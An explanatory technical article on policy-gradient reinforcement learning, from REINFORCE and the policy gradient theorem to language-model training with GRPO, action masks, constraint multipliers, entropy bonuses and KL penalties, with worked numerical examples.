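# What policy-gradient framing makes easy and hard to specify in reinforcement learning

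## Policies, returns and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and a number called the reward scores the result. Nobody shows the agent the right action. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that represent the agent directly as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. They adjust the policy in small steps to make high-reward behaviour more probable. Engineers use them to teach simulated robots to walk and to train language models to reason and follow instructions.

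The approach goes back to *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), in which Williams introduced a class of learning rules called REINFORCE and proved that their average update is in a direction that increases expected reward. Most researchers of the 1990s preferred to estimate how much reward each action leads to and then take the action with the highest estimate. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2000), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues objected that an arbitrarily small change in an estimate can flip the agent's choice, whereas a small change in a policy's parameters changes its behaviour only a little. They also proved the general result now known as the policy gradient theorem. According to Shen, Luo and colleagues in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*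 (2026), every policy-gradient algorithm for language models, including the widely used PPO and GRPO, maximises the same quantity as REINFORCE, and the algorithms differ in how they sample attempts and how they turn rewards into updates.

To use policy-gradient methods, a designer has to express a goal by assigning numbers to behaviour. This is easy for some goals and hard for others because of how the methods work, which is simple enough to describe here in full.

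### A grid world

A robot moves on a floor of four squares, starting in square A at the bottom left. B lies to its right, C lies above it, and D, diagonally opposite, holds a charging dock. Square C is wet. The robot's square is the *state*, written s, and its four possible moves (up, down, left, right) are the *actions*, written a. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. The *transition probability* P(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On this floor these probabilities are all 0 or 1; on a slippery floor they would lie in between. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. This is the *Markov property*, and the whole set-up is a *Markov decision process*.

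A *policy* π(a|s) gives each action a probability in each state. Suppose the robot's policy is to go right from A with probability 0.7 and up with probability 0.3, always go up from B, and always go right from C. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. This policy can produce only two trajectories, the dry route A–B–D and the wet route A–C–D.

Now add a *per-step reward*, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state: 10 for entering the dock, −2 for entering the wet square, 0 for anything else. The *return* R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

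R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the dry route returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the wet route −2 + 9 = 7. A robot that bumped into a wall before taking the dry route would get 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the discount penalizes delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end and puts more weight on early rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

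The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected return,

J(π) = E[R(τ)],

where E means the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. For the robot this is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 = 8.4.

There is a second way to reach the same number, and much of what follows about expressible goals rests on it. Count how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, discounting later visits by the same γ. These are the policy's *visit frequencies*:

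d(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × (probability that at time t the state is s and the action is a), summed over t.

| Square and move | Visit frequency | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| A, up | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| B, up | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 10 | 6.3 |
| C, right | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 10 | 2.7 |

The products add up to 8.4 again. In general, with per-step rewards,

J(π) = Σ d(s, a) × r(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

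where r(s, a) averages over the possible next states if the reward depends on them. Sutton and colleagues write the long-run average reward of an endless task in the same way, as state frequencies times action probabilities times rewards.

The formula is linear in the visit frequencies, since it multiplies each one by a fixed reward and adds the results. A policy whose visit frequencies lie exactly halfway between those of two other policies therefore earns a return exactly halfway between theirs. J is usually not linear in the action probabilities, because those multiply along a path. For example, if a route needs the robot to make the same choice twice, with probability q each time, the robot completes it with probability q². The formula also gives two policies with the same visit frequencies the same expected return under every per-step reward, which is one reason why such rewards cannot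 specify some tasks.

### The same terms for a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Shen and colleagues fit this into the framework by treating the prompt and the text written so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model's probability for each token in its vocabulary as the policy. Each transition appends the chosen token to the state, with no randomness. A trajectory is a prompt and a full response. Because every response ends, γ can be 1, and it is usually set to 1 so that a reward does not shrink when the response is long.

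That account holds for a single response. In a conversation, or when the model calls tools, other people and programs write part of the text, and the environment becomes uncertain again. Murphy uses a chatbot as an example of a task whose length varies for this reason.

Most language-model training uses a *trajectory-level reward*, one score for the finished response. The score may come from a fixed check, such as a test suite, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements. The episodic version of REINFORCE in Williams already used a single reward at the end of each episode. In the grid world, a trajectory-level reward extends what a per-step reward can express, because the robot's final square does not record the route it took. It adds less for a single written response, where the last state contains the whole text, so a score for the whole response is also a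 per-step reward given at the final token. Murphy notes that, in general, one can always restore the Markov property by enlarging the state to include the entire past. This creates an enormous number of states, nearly all of which the policy will visit at most once.

The visit frequencies also simplify, because a response passes through any given opening at most once. The frequency of an opening followed by a token is therefore the probability that the response starts with that opening and token. Expected return is then the sum over all complete responses of each one's probability times its score. This form fits only scores computed from one response at a time, which excludes scores that compare several responses.

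### Deriving the policy gradient

Let θ be the policy's adjustable numbers, in practice the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J rises as each one increases, and a small step in its direction raises J the fastest. The task is to compute ∇J from attempts alone.

Start with the probability of a trajectory. It is the probability of the starting state, written ρ(s₀), times a policy factor and an environment factor for each step:

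p(τ) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

The expected return is a sum over all trajectories, J = Σ p(τ) R(τ). Changing θ changes the probabilities p(τ) and leaves the returns R(τ) alone, so

∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ).

This is correct and of little use. There are far too many trajectories to add up, and the sum is not an average over the policy's own behaviour, so running the policy a few times gives no direct estimate of it. A piece of school calculus repairs that. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, which rearranges to ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting,

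∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)].

Now it is an average, and sampling can estimate it. The logarithm does a second service, because it turns the long product into a sum:

log p(τ) = log ρ(s₀) + Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

Only the middle sum contains θ. The starting state and the transition probabilities belong to the environment, so their derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters are zero and they drop out. What remains is the policy gradient:

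∇J = E[R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

REINFORCE runs the policy several times. For each attempt, it finds the direction in θ that would make the attempt's actions more probable and multiplies that direction by the attempt's return. It then averages the results and takes a small step along the average. The designer has to be able to run attempts and score them, but doesn't need a model of how the floor slips or how a user will reply. Because the return is only a multiplier, nobody has to differentiate it.

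*Policy Gradients*, a 2026 lecture in Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course, compares the policy gradient formula with imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy demonstrations. Both sum ∇log π terms, but imitation learning uses the demonstrator's actions and weights every example equally, while the policy gradient uses the policy's own actions and weights each attempt by its reward.

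Two refinements leave the expected gradient unchanged. An action cannot affect rewards that arrived before it, so one may weight each action by the rewards that follow it and discard the earlier ones, which only add noise. The other is the form in which Sutton and colleagues stated their theorem:

∇J = Σ d(s) Σ Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s), summed over states and then over actions.

Here d(s) is the discounted frequency of state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state. The gradient has no term for the change in d(s), even though changing the policy changes which states the agent visits, because Q already includes the effect of those changes. Without that term, the gradient is practical to estimate from ordinary experience.

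The second line of the derivation assumes that the reward does not depend on θ. If it does, the product rule adds a further term, E[∇R(τ)], which the formula leaves out. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training a small "student" model under a frozen "teacher", states this assumption and treats the reward as a fixed number. Other work often leaves it unstated, although many developers use a reward that conflicts with it. They add a *KL penalty*, a charge for the difference between the trained policy's probabilities and those of a fixed earlier policy, the *reference policy*. The penalty contains log π and so depends on θ. Shen and colleagues report that software usually computes the whole reward once, when it samples the response, and then holds it fixed. For the KL penalty, this causes no error on average at the moment of sampling, since the missing term is a multiple of E[∇log π], which is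 zero because probabilities sum to one. For other rewards computed from the policy's own probabilities, the missing term is generally not zero.

Williams made a related assumption, that the environment draws its inputs and rewards from distributions that do not change over time. If human graders become stricter during training, the same policy earns a lower return in June than in May, so there is no single fixed objective to maximize.

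### One update by hand

Shrink the grid to a single state with two actions, left and right, after which the attempt ends. The policy has one parameter, w, and goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Let y be 1 if the agent went right and 0 if it went left. Differentiating the log-probability of the action it took gives y − p, so the policy-gradient update is

change in w = α × r × (y − p),

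where r is the reward and α is the learning rate, the size of the step. Williams derived this rule as one of his first examples.

In this example, right earns 1 and left earns 0.4. The policy starts with p = 0.25, so w ≈ −1.10. We set α = 1, much larger than anyone would use in practice, to make the effect visible.

If the agent goes right, w changes by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.25) = +0.75 to −0.35, and the probability of going right rises from 0.25 to 0.41. If it goes left, w changes by 1 × 0.4 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.10 to −1.20, and the probability of going right falls to 0.23.

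The agent goes left three times in four, and each of those updates pushes the policy towards the worse action, because left earns a positive reward and the rule makes any positively rewarded action more probable. The average update is still correct. It is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.10) = 0.1125, and the exact expected return, J = p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p, has the same derivative with respect to w, 0.6 × p(1 − p) = 0.6 × 0.1875 = 0.1125. On average, the larger but less frequent updates towards right outweigh the updates towards left. With few samples they may not, which is why practical algorithms first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward.

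A language model's update has the same form, but with tens of thousands of actions instead of two. The network gives each token a raw score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the change in each logit when training acts on one sampled token. The sampled token's logit changes by η × A × (1 − π), and every other token's logit changes by −η × A × π. Here π is that token's own probability, η is the learning rate, and A is the *advantage*, which is how much better the response scored than the baseline. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the model samples the one at 0.2, and η × A = 1. The sampled token's logit rises by 0.8, and the other two logits fall by 0.7 and 0.1.

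### Three senses of "specify"

To say that a designer can specify a goal may mean any of three things.

A designer can *express* a goal if, under some reward, the policies with the highest expected return are the ones the designer wants. Whether such a reward exists is a mathematical question. The answer depends on whether the designer allows per-step or trajectory-level rewards, but not on how anyone would find the reward or the policy.

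Being able to express a goal does not guarantee that the designer can *train* a policy to achieve it, meaning that updates to a given starting policy produce the intended behaviour within a finite number of attempts. Sutton and colleagues proved that a version of the policy-gradient method converges to a *locally* optimal policy, one that no small change improves, but a much better policy may exist.

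The designer may also be able to *write the reward down* as a program, a trained model or a set of instructions to graders that gives a number for any behaviour. "Tell a story that this reader will find funny" is easy to express as a trajectory-level reward, which scores every possible story by how much it amuses the reader, but nobody has a list of those scores.

In an example from the Stanford lecture, a reward that describes the task reasonably well still leads to a bad policy update. A simulated humanoid robot is to learn to walk, and the reward is its forward velocity, which is negative if it moves backwards. This reward takes one line of code, and it suits the task because over a long attempt a robot that walks or runs covers more ground than one that has fallen over. In the first training batch of five attempts, the robot falls backwards; falls forwards; stands still; takes one small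 step forward and then falls backwards; and takes one large step backwards and then a small one forwards. The forward fall has the highest total reward, so the gradient makes falling forward more probable. The attempt with a real step forward ended in a backward fall, and its total counts against the step as well as the fall. A larger batch would help, as would crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it, and neither requires changing the reward.

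The lecture's other robot folds jackets, and its reward is harder to specify. The reward is 1 for a neatly folded jacket, 0.5 for one folded with some wrinkles, and 0 for one not folded, but a person or a program still has to judge whether each jacket is neat. This reward also causes a problem in training. In a batch where one attempt ignores the jacket, one folds only the sleeves, one flattens it and one folds it, the first three all score 0, so the update cannot distinguish the attempt that nearly succeeded from the one that never touched the jacket.

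### What a designer chooses besides the reward

The reward is the most visible place where a designer's intentions enter, but J depends on everything else in the set-up too.

The choice of states limits what a policy can tell apart. Murphy gives the example of a robot whose camera shows a door. Many places in a building look like that, and each may call for a different action. If the state is only the current image, the policy has to treat all of these places alike, whatever the reward. The choice of actions limits the policy more directly. For example, a language model that cannot run code will not learn to check its answers by running code.

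Changing the discount factor γ can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 after one step or a reward of 2 after ten, and each reward is multiplied by γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are worth 0.90 and 0.70, so the best policy takes the smaller, earlier one. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.99 and 1.81, so the best policy waits for the larger one. A designer who chooses γ to stabilize training therefore also specifies, perhaps unintentionally, how patient the agent should be. Murphy points out that for an agent acting every tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds.

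Training situations matter because J is an average over starting states. For a language model, the starting states are prompts, and the mix of prompts determines how much each kind of task counts. Doubling the share of mathematics problems doubles the weight of success at mathematics in J. Training on a narrow mix also does not specify what the policy will do outside it. Some video games generate a new level for every attempt, so an agent trained on them has to cope with a family of related environments and cannot just memorise one.

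The starting policy affects the result of training, but it is easy to overlook because the formula for J does not include it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared snapshots of the language model OLMo from different points in its original training. Two snapshots each had 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

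A second experiment held even the responses fixed. The researchers trained two OLMo-2 snapshots, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, on identical stored responses with identical, randomly assigned rewards. On responses that the later snapshot had written, the earlier one gained 2.9 percentage points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. On responses from the earlier snapshot, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. The runs varied a great deal, and the experiment covered one model family on one kind of problem. Still, both snapshots trained on the same responses and rewards, so the difference has to come from the policy that training started with.

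Mao and colleagues found that the prompts also mattered. They replaced the questions with random tokens, kept the rewards random, and trained another snapshot that began at 20.5% accuracy on real problems. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs finished at 68.5%. No run ever exceeded 23% when the prompts contained only random tokens.

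## What is easy to specify

Because the policy gradient uses the return only as a multiplier, a designer can train on any score, even one that nobody could write a formula for. The designer can also add terms to the objective that act directly on the policy's probabilities, such as terms that ban an action, reward randomness or penalize moving away from an earlier policy.

### Scores on finished behaviour

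Suppose a language model is to write a program that finds the median of a list of numbers. The designer writes tests, such as that the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2 and the list 4, 1, 2, 3 should give 2.5. The model writes a program, a computer runs it on every test, and the reward is 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the conventional reward for training on code.

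Most machine-learning methods could not use this reward directly, because they follow the slope of an error measure and this reward has no useful slope. Most one-character changes to a program leave its score unchanged, and a few flip it between 0 and 1. The score also depends on the whole program, is available only at the end, and comes from a compiler and an operating system that are impractical to write as an equation.

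Grosse and Ba's *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20* explains why policy-gradient methods can handle discontinuous rewards, which are common. If the policy samples its actions, the expected return is a continuous function of the policy's parameters. For example, suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A small change in the weights that raises the chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.31 also raises the expected return from 0.30 to 0.31. The method can also treat the reward and the environment as black boxes.

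The score may also depend on how the agent reached its result. A designer can search a coding agent's log and give 1 only if the agent ran the tests before it reported success. Another might subtract a point for every file the agent changed outside the project folder. The derivation covers these rewards, which depend on the order of events or on a running count, because R(τ) can be a score for the whole trajectory. However, a single score at the end weights every action alike, because crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it requires rewards that arrive at known times.

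A person can also supply the reward. A customer can rate a finished conversation from 1 to 5 without explaining the rating, and the designer does not have to know what the customer liked. But training can require hundreds of thousands of scores. In each training run, Li and colleagues made 768 updates, each on 64 problems with 16 programs per problem, for a total of 786,432 scored programs. A test suite can score that many, but people mostly cannot, so developers who start from human judgements usually train a reward model to imitate those judgements.

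### No target answer

Supervised learning, the more common way to train a neural network, requires an example answer for the network to imitate. For the median task, someone would supply a program, and training would make each of its tokens more probable. A different program that worked just as well would count as wrong wherever it differed from the supplied one, even in a variable name. The tests accept any program that passes, including one that nobody on the project would have thought of. The designer only has to be able to recognize a solution, not produce one, which saves a lot of work on tasks where checking is much easier than solving.

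Grosse and Ba set the two kinds of update side by side on a toy problem, recognizing handwritten digits. The network gives each digit k a probability yₖ. Supervised learning changes the logit of digit k by

α × (tₖ − yₖ),

where tₖ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. In the reinforcement-learning version, the network samples a guess from its own probabilities and earns r = 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The change is then

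α × r × (aₖ − yₖ),

where aₖ is 1 for the guessed digit and 0 for the others. After a correct guess the two changes are identical. After a wrong guess the second is zero, and the network gets no information about which digit would have been right.

The network guesses correctly with the probability it assigns to the correct digit, so its average reinforcement-learning update equals the supervised update multiplied by that probability. This factor is about a tenth for an untrained network choosing among ten digits, and a millionth for a response that a language model would write once in a million attempts. Grosse and Ba remark that nobody would train a digit classifier this way.

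### Noisy updates and silent groups

If the one-parameter policy from the earlier worked update goes right once in a hundred attempts on average, and the reward is 1 for going right and 0 for going left, then with a learning rate of 1 the average update is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. On average, 99 attempts in 100 give an update of 0, and the other gives 0.99. The standard deviation of a single update is about ten times the average, so the designer needs about 100 attempts before the random error in the estimate is as small as the average update itself.

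*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that a common form of the update gives every step of a model's reasoning the same weight. Long attempts therefore make the noise worse, and only averaging over many attempts can separate a mistake from the good steps around it.

Some batches contain no signal at all. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of G responses to each prompt and computes the advantage of each from the group's own scores:

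advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, the reward here can be any single number. If every response in the group earns the same reward, however, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard software then sets the advantages to zero, and the prompt contributes nothing. For right-or-wrong rewards, Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives the probability of such a group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that one response is right. With groups of eight:

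| Chance that one response is right | Chance that all eight score the same |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 43% |
| 1 | 100% |

These silent groups are common. Before any reinforcement learning, Koyluoglu had the small language model Qwen3-1.7B attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. On 51.4% of the problems, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Groups with mixed results also differ in how much they can contribute to the gradient. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), which presents a method for allocating attempts, bounds the size of the reward-driven gradient by a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. That bound is highest when half the responses are right.

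When the policy's chance of solving a problem is p = 0.01, a group of attempts may all fail and give no gradient, but the true gradient is not zero, and more attempts would eventually reveal it. At p = 0 the true gradient is zero, so the policy will never improve on that problem by practising it, even if the unit tests express the goal perfectly. Practice on other problems may still raise its chance above zero.

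Developers can avoid some of the waste by choosing prompts more carefully. The training system *DAPO* (2025) generates responses to more prompts than it needs and discards the silent groups, in which the responses are all right or all wrong. Koyluoglu instead predicts which prompts will give mixed results before generating any responses. On a mathematics task, this removed between 55% and 96% of the silent groups, depending on the batch settings, and raised the best accuracy from 41.6% to 42.9%. DAPO needed about twice as many responses to reach the same accuracy. Both methods shift attempts towards prompts that already have a gradient, but neither can create a gradient where p = 0.

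A designer might instead change the reward, for instance by rewarding the fraction of tests a program passes. This is as easy to write as the all-or-nothing reward, and it can score failing programs differently from one another. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on three language models and found no reliable gain from the fractional one. In their main experiment, the fractional reward gave faster progress early in training, but final success rates for a single attempt were almost equal, at 40.9% for the fractional reward and 40.6% for the all-or-nothing one. With 16 attempts per problem, the fractional reward did worse, at 55.6% against 57.6%. On another model, Qwen3-4B, it also did worse on single attempts, at 44.2% against 46.4%.

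Li and colleagues attribute the result to the direction of the updates, because the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. Lack of signal does not explain the result, since 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained three or more distinct scores. In the example of finding a median, a program that returns the middle item of the sorted list passes every test with an odd number of items, though it has no method for lists of even length. A program that uses the right method but prints its answer in the wrong format fails every test.

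### When the best policy is random

A policy-gradient method adjusts action probabilities directly, so it can settle on any value between 0 and 1. The short corridor, a standard textbook example, shows where this matters. Three squares lie in a row, with a goal to the right of the third. The agent starts in the first square, can move left or right, and receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. Moving left in the first square leaves it where it is. In the second square, "right" moves it left and "left" moves it right. All three squares look the same to the agent, so it must use the same probability p of choosing "right" in each.

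Write v₁, v₂ and v₃ for the expected return from each square, without discounting. Each is −1 for the next step plus the average of what follows:

v₁ = −1 + p v₂ + (1 − p) v₁

v₂ = −1 + p v₁ + (1 − p) v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1 − p) v₂

The third equation has no term for "right" because that move reaches the goal, after which there are no more rewards. Solving for the starting square gives

v₁ = −(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)).

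| p | Expected return from the start |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −82.1 |
| 0.5 | −12.0 |
| 0.59 | −11.7 |
| 0.95 | −44.2 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0, so the best value is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. An agent that always chooses "right" moves back and forth between the first two squares forever, and one that always chooses "left" never leaves the first, so neither deterministic rule reaches the goal. A method that estimates the value of each action, takes the better one and picks at random one time in ten can only choose "right" with probability 0.95 or 0.05. A policy-gradient method can adjust p to 0.59.

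Randomness helps here only because the squares look alike. If the agent could tell them apart, it would choose "right", "left", "right" and finish in three steps, for a return of −3. An agent that couldn't tell them apart but could count its own steps could do the same.

When the agent observes the full state and receives per-step rewards, some optimal policy is deterministic, at least if the numbers of states and actions are finite. The expected return from a state is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average cannot exceed the highest action value, so putting all the probability on the best action loses nothing. Doing so in every state gives a deterministic policy at least as good as the original. Murphy therefore writes the optimal policy as the rule that takes the highest-valued action in each state. The argument fails in the corridor because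 the agent cannot change its action in the second square without also changing it in the first and third.

In a fully observed task, a designer therefore cannot use the reward alone to make choosing randomly among actions strictly better than always picking a single best one. If several actions tie for best, choosing randomly among them does no harm. A language model observes all the text so far, so Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) conclude in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing a plain score would leave it producing only its highest-scoring responses. A designer who wants a different result has to add something besides the score to the objective.

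### Forbidden actions

A ban on an action is about the easiest thing to specify. An *action mask* sets the forbidden action's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. In the four-square grid, masking "up" in square A ensures that the robot stays out of the wet square during and after training. With a negative reward, the robot would have to enter the wet square a few times before it learned to avoid it.

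The mask has to stay in place after training. Because a masked action has probability zero, the update rule never lowers its logit, and the action may return immediately if someone removes the mask. The designer also has to be able to recognize the forbidden action at the moment of choice. Blocking a list of swear words is simple, but an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words.

A ban on whole responses is a different specification, even when it forbids the same words. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that should never curse and should otherwise behave as before. They write the goal as a target distribution:

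π*(y) = π_ref(y) × b(y) / Z.

Here y is a complete response, π_ref is the model's original policy, b(y) is 0 if the response contains a curse and 1 if it doesn't, and Z rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. One can sample from this distribution without training by discarding every response that contains a curse and drawing again.

A designer who wants a model to stop cursing but "otherwise behave as before" has to decide whether that means masking the curse word or discarding every response that contains it. Both methods eliminate cursing. Suppose the original model begins half its replies with "What a" and half with "Thank you", and that it curses after "What a" nine times in ten but never after "Thank you". With the mask, half the replies still begin with "What a", and the model uses another word where it would have cursed. Discarding whole responses removes nine tenths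 of the "What a" replies, so their share falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

### Limits with a learned price

Some behaviour is acceptable in moderation. For example, a delivery robot might earn a return of 9 if it cuts through a busy hall and 7 if it goes round. If the building's manager tolerates the short cut on at most 10% of trips, the highest expected return is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.2.

The usual way to enforce such a limit is to charge λ for each use of the hall and let an algorithm find the right charge. After each batch of trips, it updates

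λ ← max(0, λ + η × (observed share of trips through the hall − 0.1)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Too many trips through the hall raise the charge, and too few lower it. The quantity λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price that the algorithm adjusts to meet a constraint. The designer can state the limit as a share of trips and never has to work out what one trip through the hall is worth in units of reward.

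In this example, the right penalty λ is 2. With a lower penalty, the robot does best by always using the hall, and with a higher one, by never using it. At 2, both routes are worth 7, so using the hall on 10% of trips earns the same reward as using it on all of them. No fixed penalty therefore specifies the limit. Continually adjusting λ does, but the policy may swing above and below 10% as λ moves around 2, and the constraint may hold only as an average over training. The constraint also allows any single trip to go through the hall. A mask is better for ruling out something that must never happen, provided the designer can identify the action in advance.

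### Entropy bonuses

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions.

Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 0.69, two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, and a certain choice has an entropy of 0. To add an *entropy bonus*, the designer adds a multiple of the entropy H to the objective, so that more random policies score higher. This is usually meant to stop the policy from settling on one behaviour before it has tried enough others.

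Entropy can collapse quickly during training. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tracked its average entropy per token. It began at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps, and soon came close to zero.

An entropy bonus takes one line of code, but it is crude. Xu and colleagues object that it raises entropy indiscriminately and can overwhelm the reward signal, and that results depend heavily on the size of the multiplier. The bonus is indiscriminate because its formula contains only probabilities, so it rewards uncertainty between two good opening sentences as much as uncertainty between the right and the wrong digit in a sum. A language model's entropy is highest when it picks every token uniformly from its vocabulary, which produces gibberish.

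### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty replaces "stay random" with "stay close to this policy". For one prompt, with r(y) as the score of a response y, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The second sum is the *KL divergence* of the trained policy from the reference policy. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

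The best policy has an exact formula. Differentiating J with respect to the probability of one response gives

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β.

At the maximum, this rate has to be the same for every response that the reference policy can produce. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise J. The last term, −β, is the same for every response anyway, so r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) must equal some constant. Rearranging gives

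π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well, by rewriting the objective as β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. That divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

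According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005) obtained it for control problems, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference policy gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and only the rarer answer earns a reward, of 1. With β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is 7.39. The rarer answer has a weight of 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739 and the common one keeps its weight of 0.9, so the new probability of the rewarded answer is 0.739/1.639, or 0.45. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives:

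| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability of the rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

With β = 0.5, the best policy still gives the worthless answer more than half the time. A policy that always gave the rewarded answer would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, for a total of −0.15, which is worse than not training. The best policy gets an average reward of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.20, for a total of 0.25.

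An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy gives every action the same probability, because the divergence then equals a constant minus the entropy. With two answers, the same rewards and β = 0.5, the probability of the rewarded answer would reach 0.88 under this uniform reference, compared with 0.45 when the reference gives that answer a probability of 0.1.

For problems with several steps, *Advantage Matching* (2026) derives a version for each action. The probability π*(a|s) is proportional to π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q*(s, a)/β), where Q* is the best achievable value after that action, measured as future rewards minus future penalties.

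### What a KL penalty leaves open

A KL penalty lets a designer ask for many behaviors without describing them. The reference policy already writes grammatical sentences, stays on topic and writes recipes differently from legal notices. The reward can leave these behaviors out because a policy that lost them would have to move far from the reference, which the penalty discourages. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, a rule for updating beliefs on evidence, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

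Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal framework for fine-tuning language models. In their view, maximizing reward without the KL penalty ruins a model, while methods that minimize a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning, so they credit the penalty for the good results. Later practice weakens the claim that a model is ruined without the penalty. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty in their experiments on code, and after 768 updates their main model solved 57.6% of problems when given 16 attempts and 40.6% when given one, so it had evidently not collapsed onto one program per problem. Korbak and colleagues describe the result of unlimited optimization, and a training run of ordinary length can stop well before that point. Their point about specification still holds, because once a designer adds the penalty, the reward and the reference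 policy define the goal together.

The penalty also makes the scale of the reward matter. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged when there is no penalty, but with the penalty it has the same effect as halving β. In the example, this raises the probability of the rewarded answer from 0.45 to 0.86. The designer therefore has to decide how much divergence a point of reward is worth, and Korbak and colleagues admit that their Bayesian interpretation gives little help in choosing such settings.

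A penalized response becomes rare but not impossible. If the reference policy produces some unwanted response 1% of the time, a reward of −1 with β = 0.25 cuts that to about 0.02%. Only a reference probability of zero rules a response out, whether the response is excellent or terrible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the policy cannot then give the response any probability, since the divergence would be infinite.

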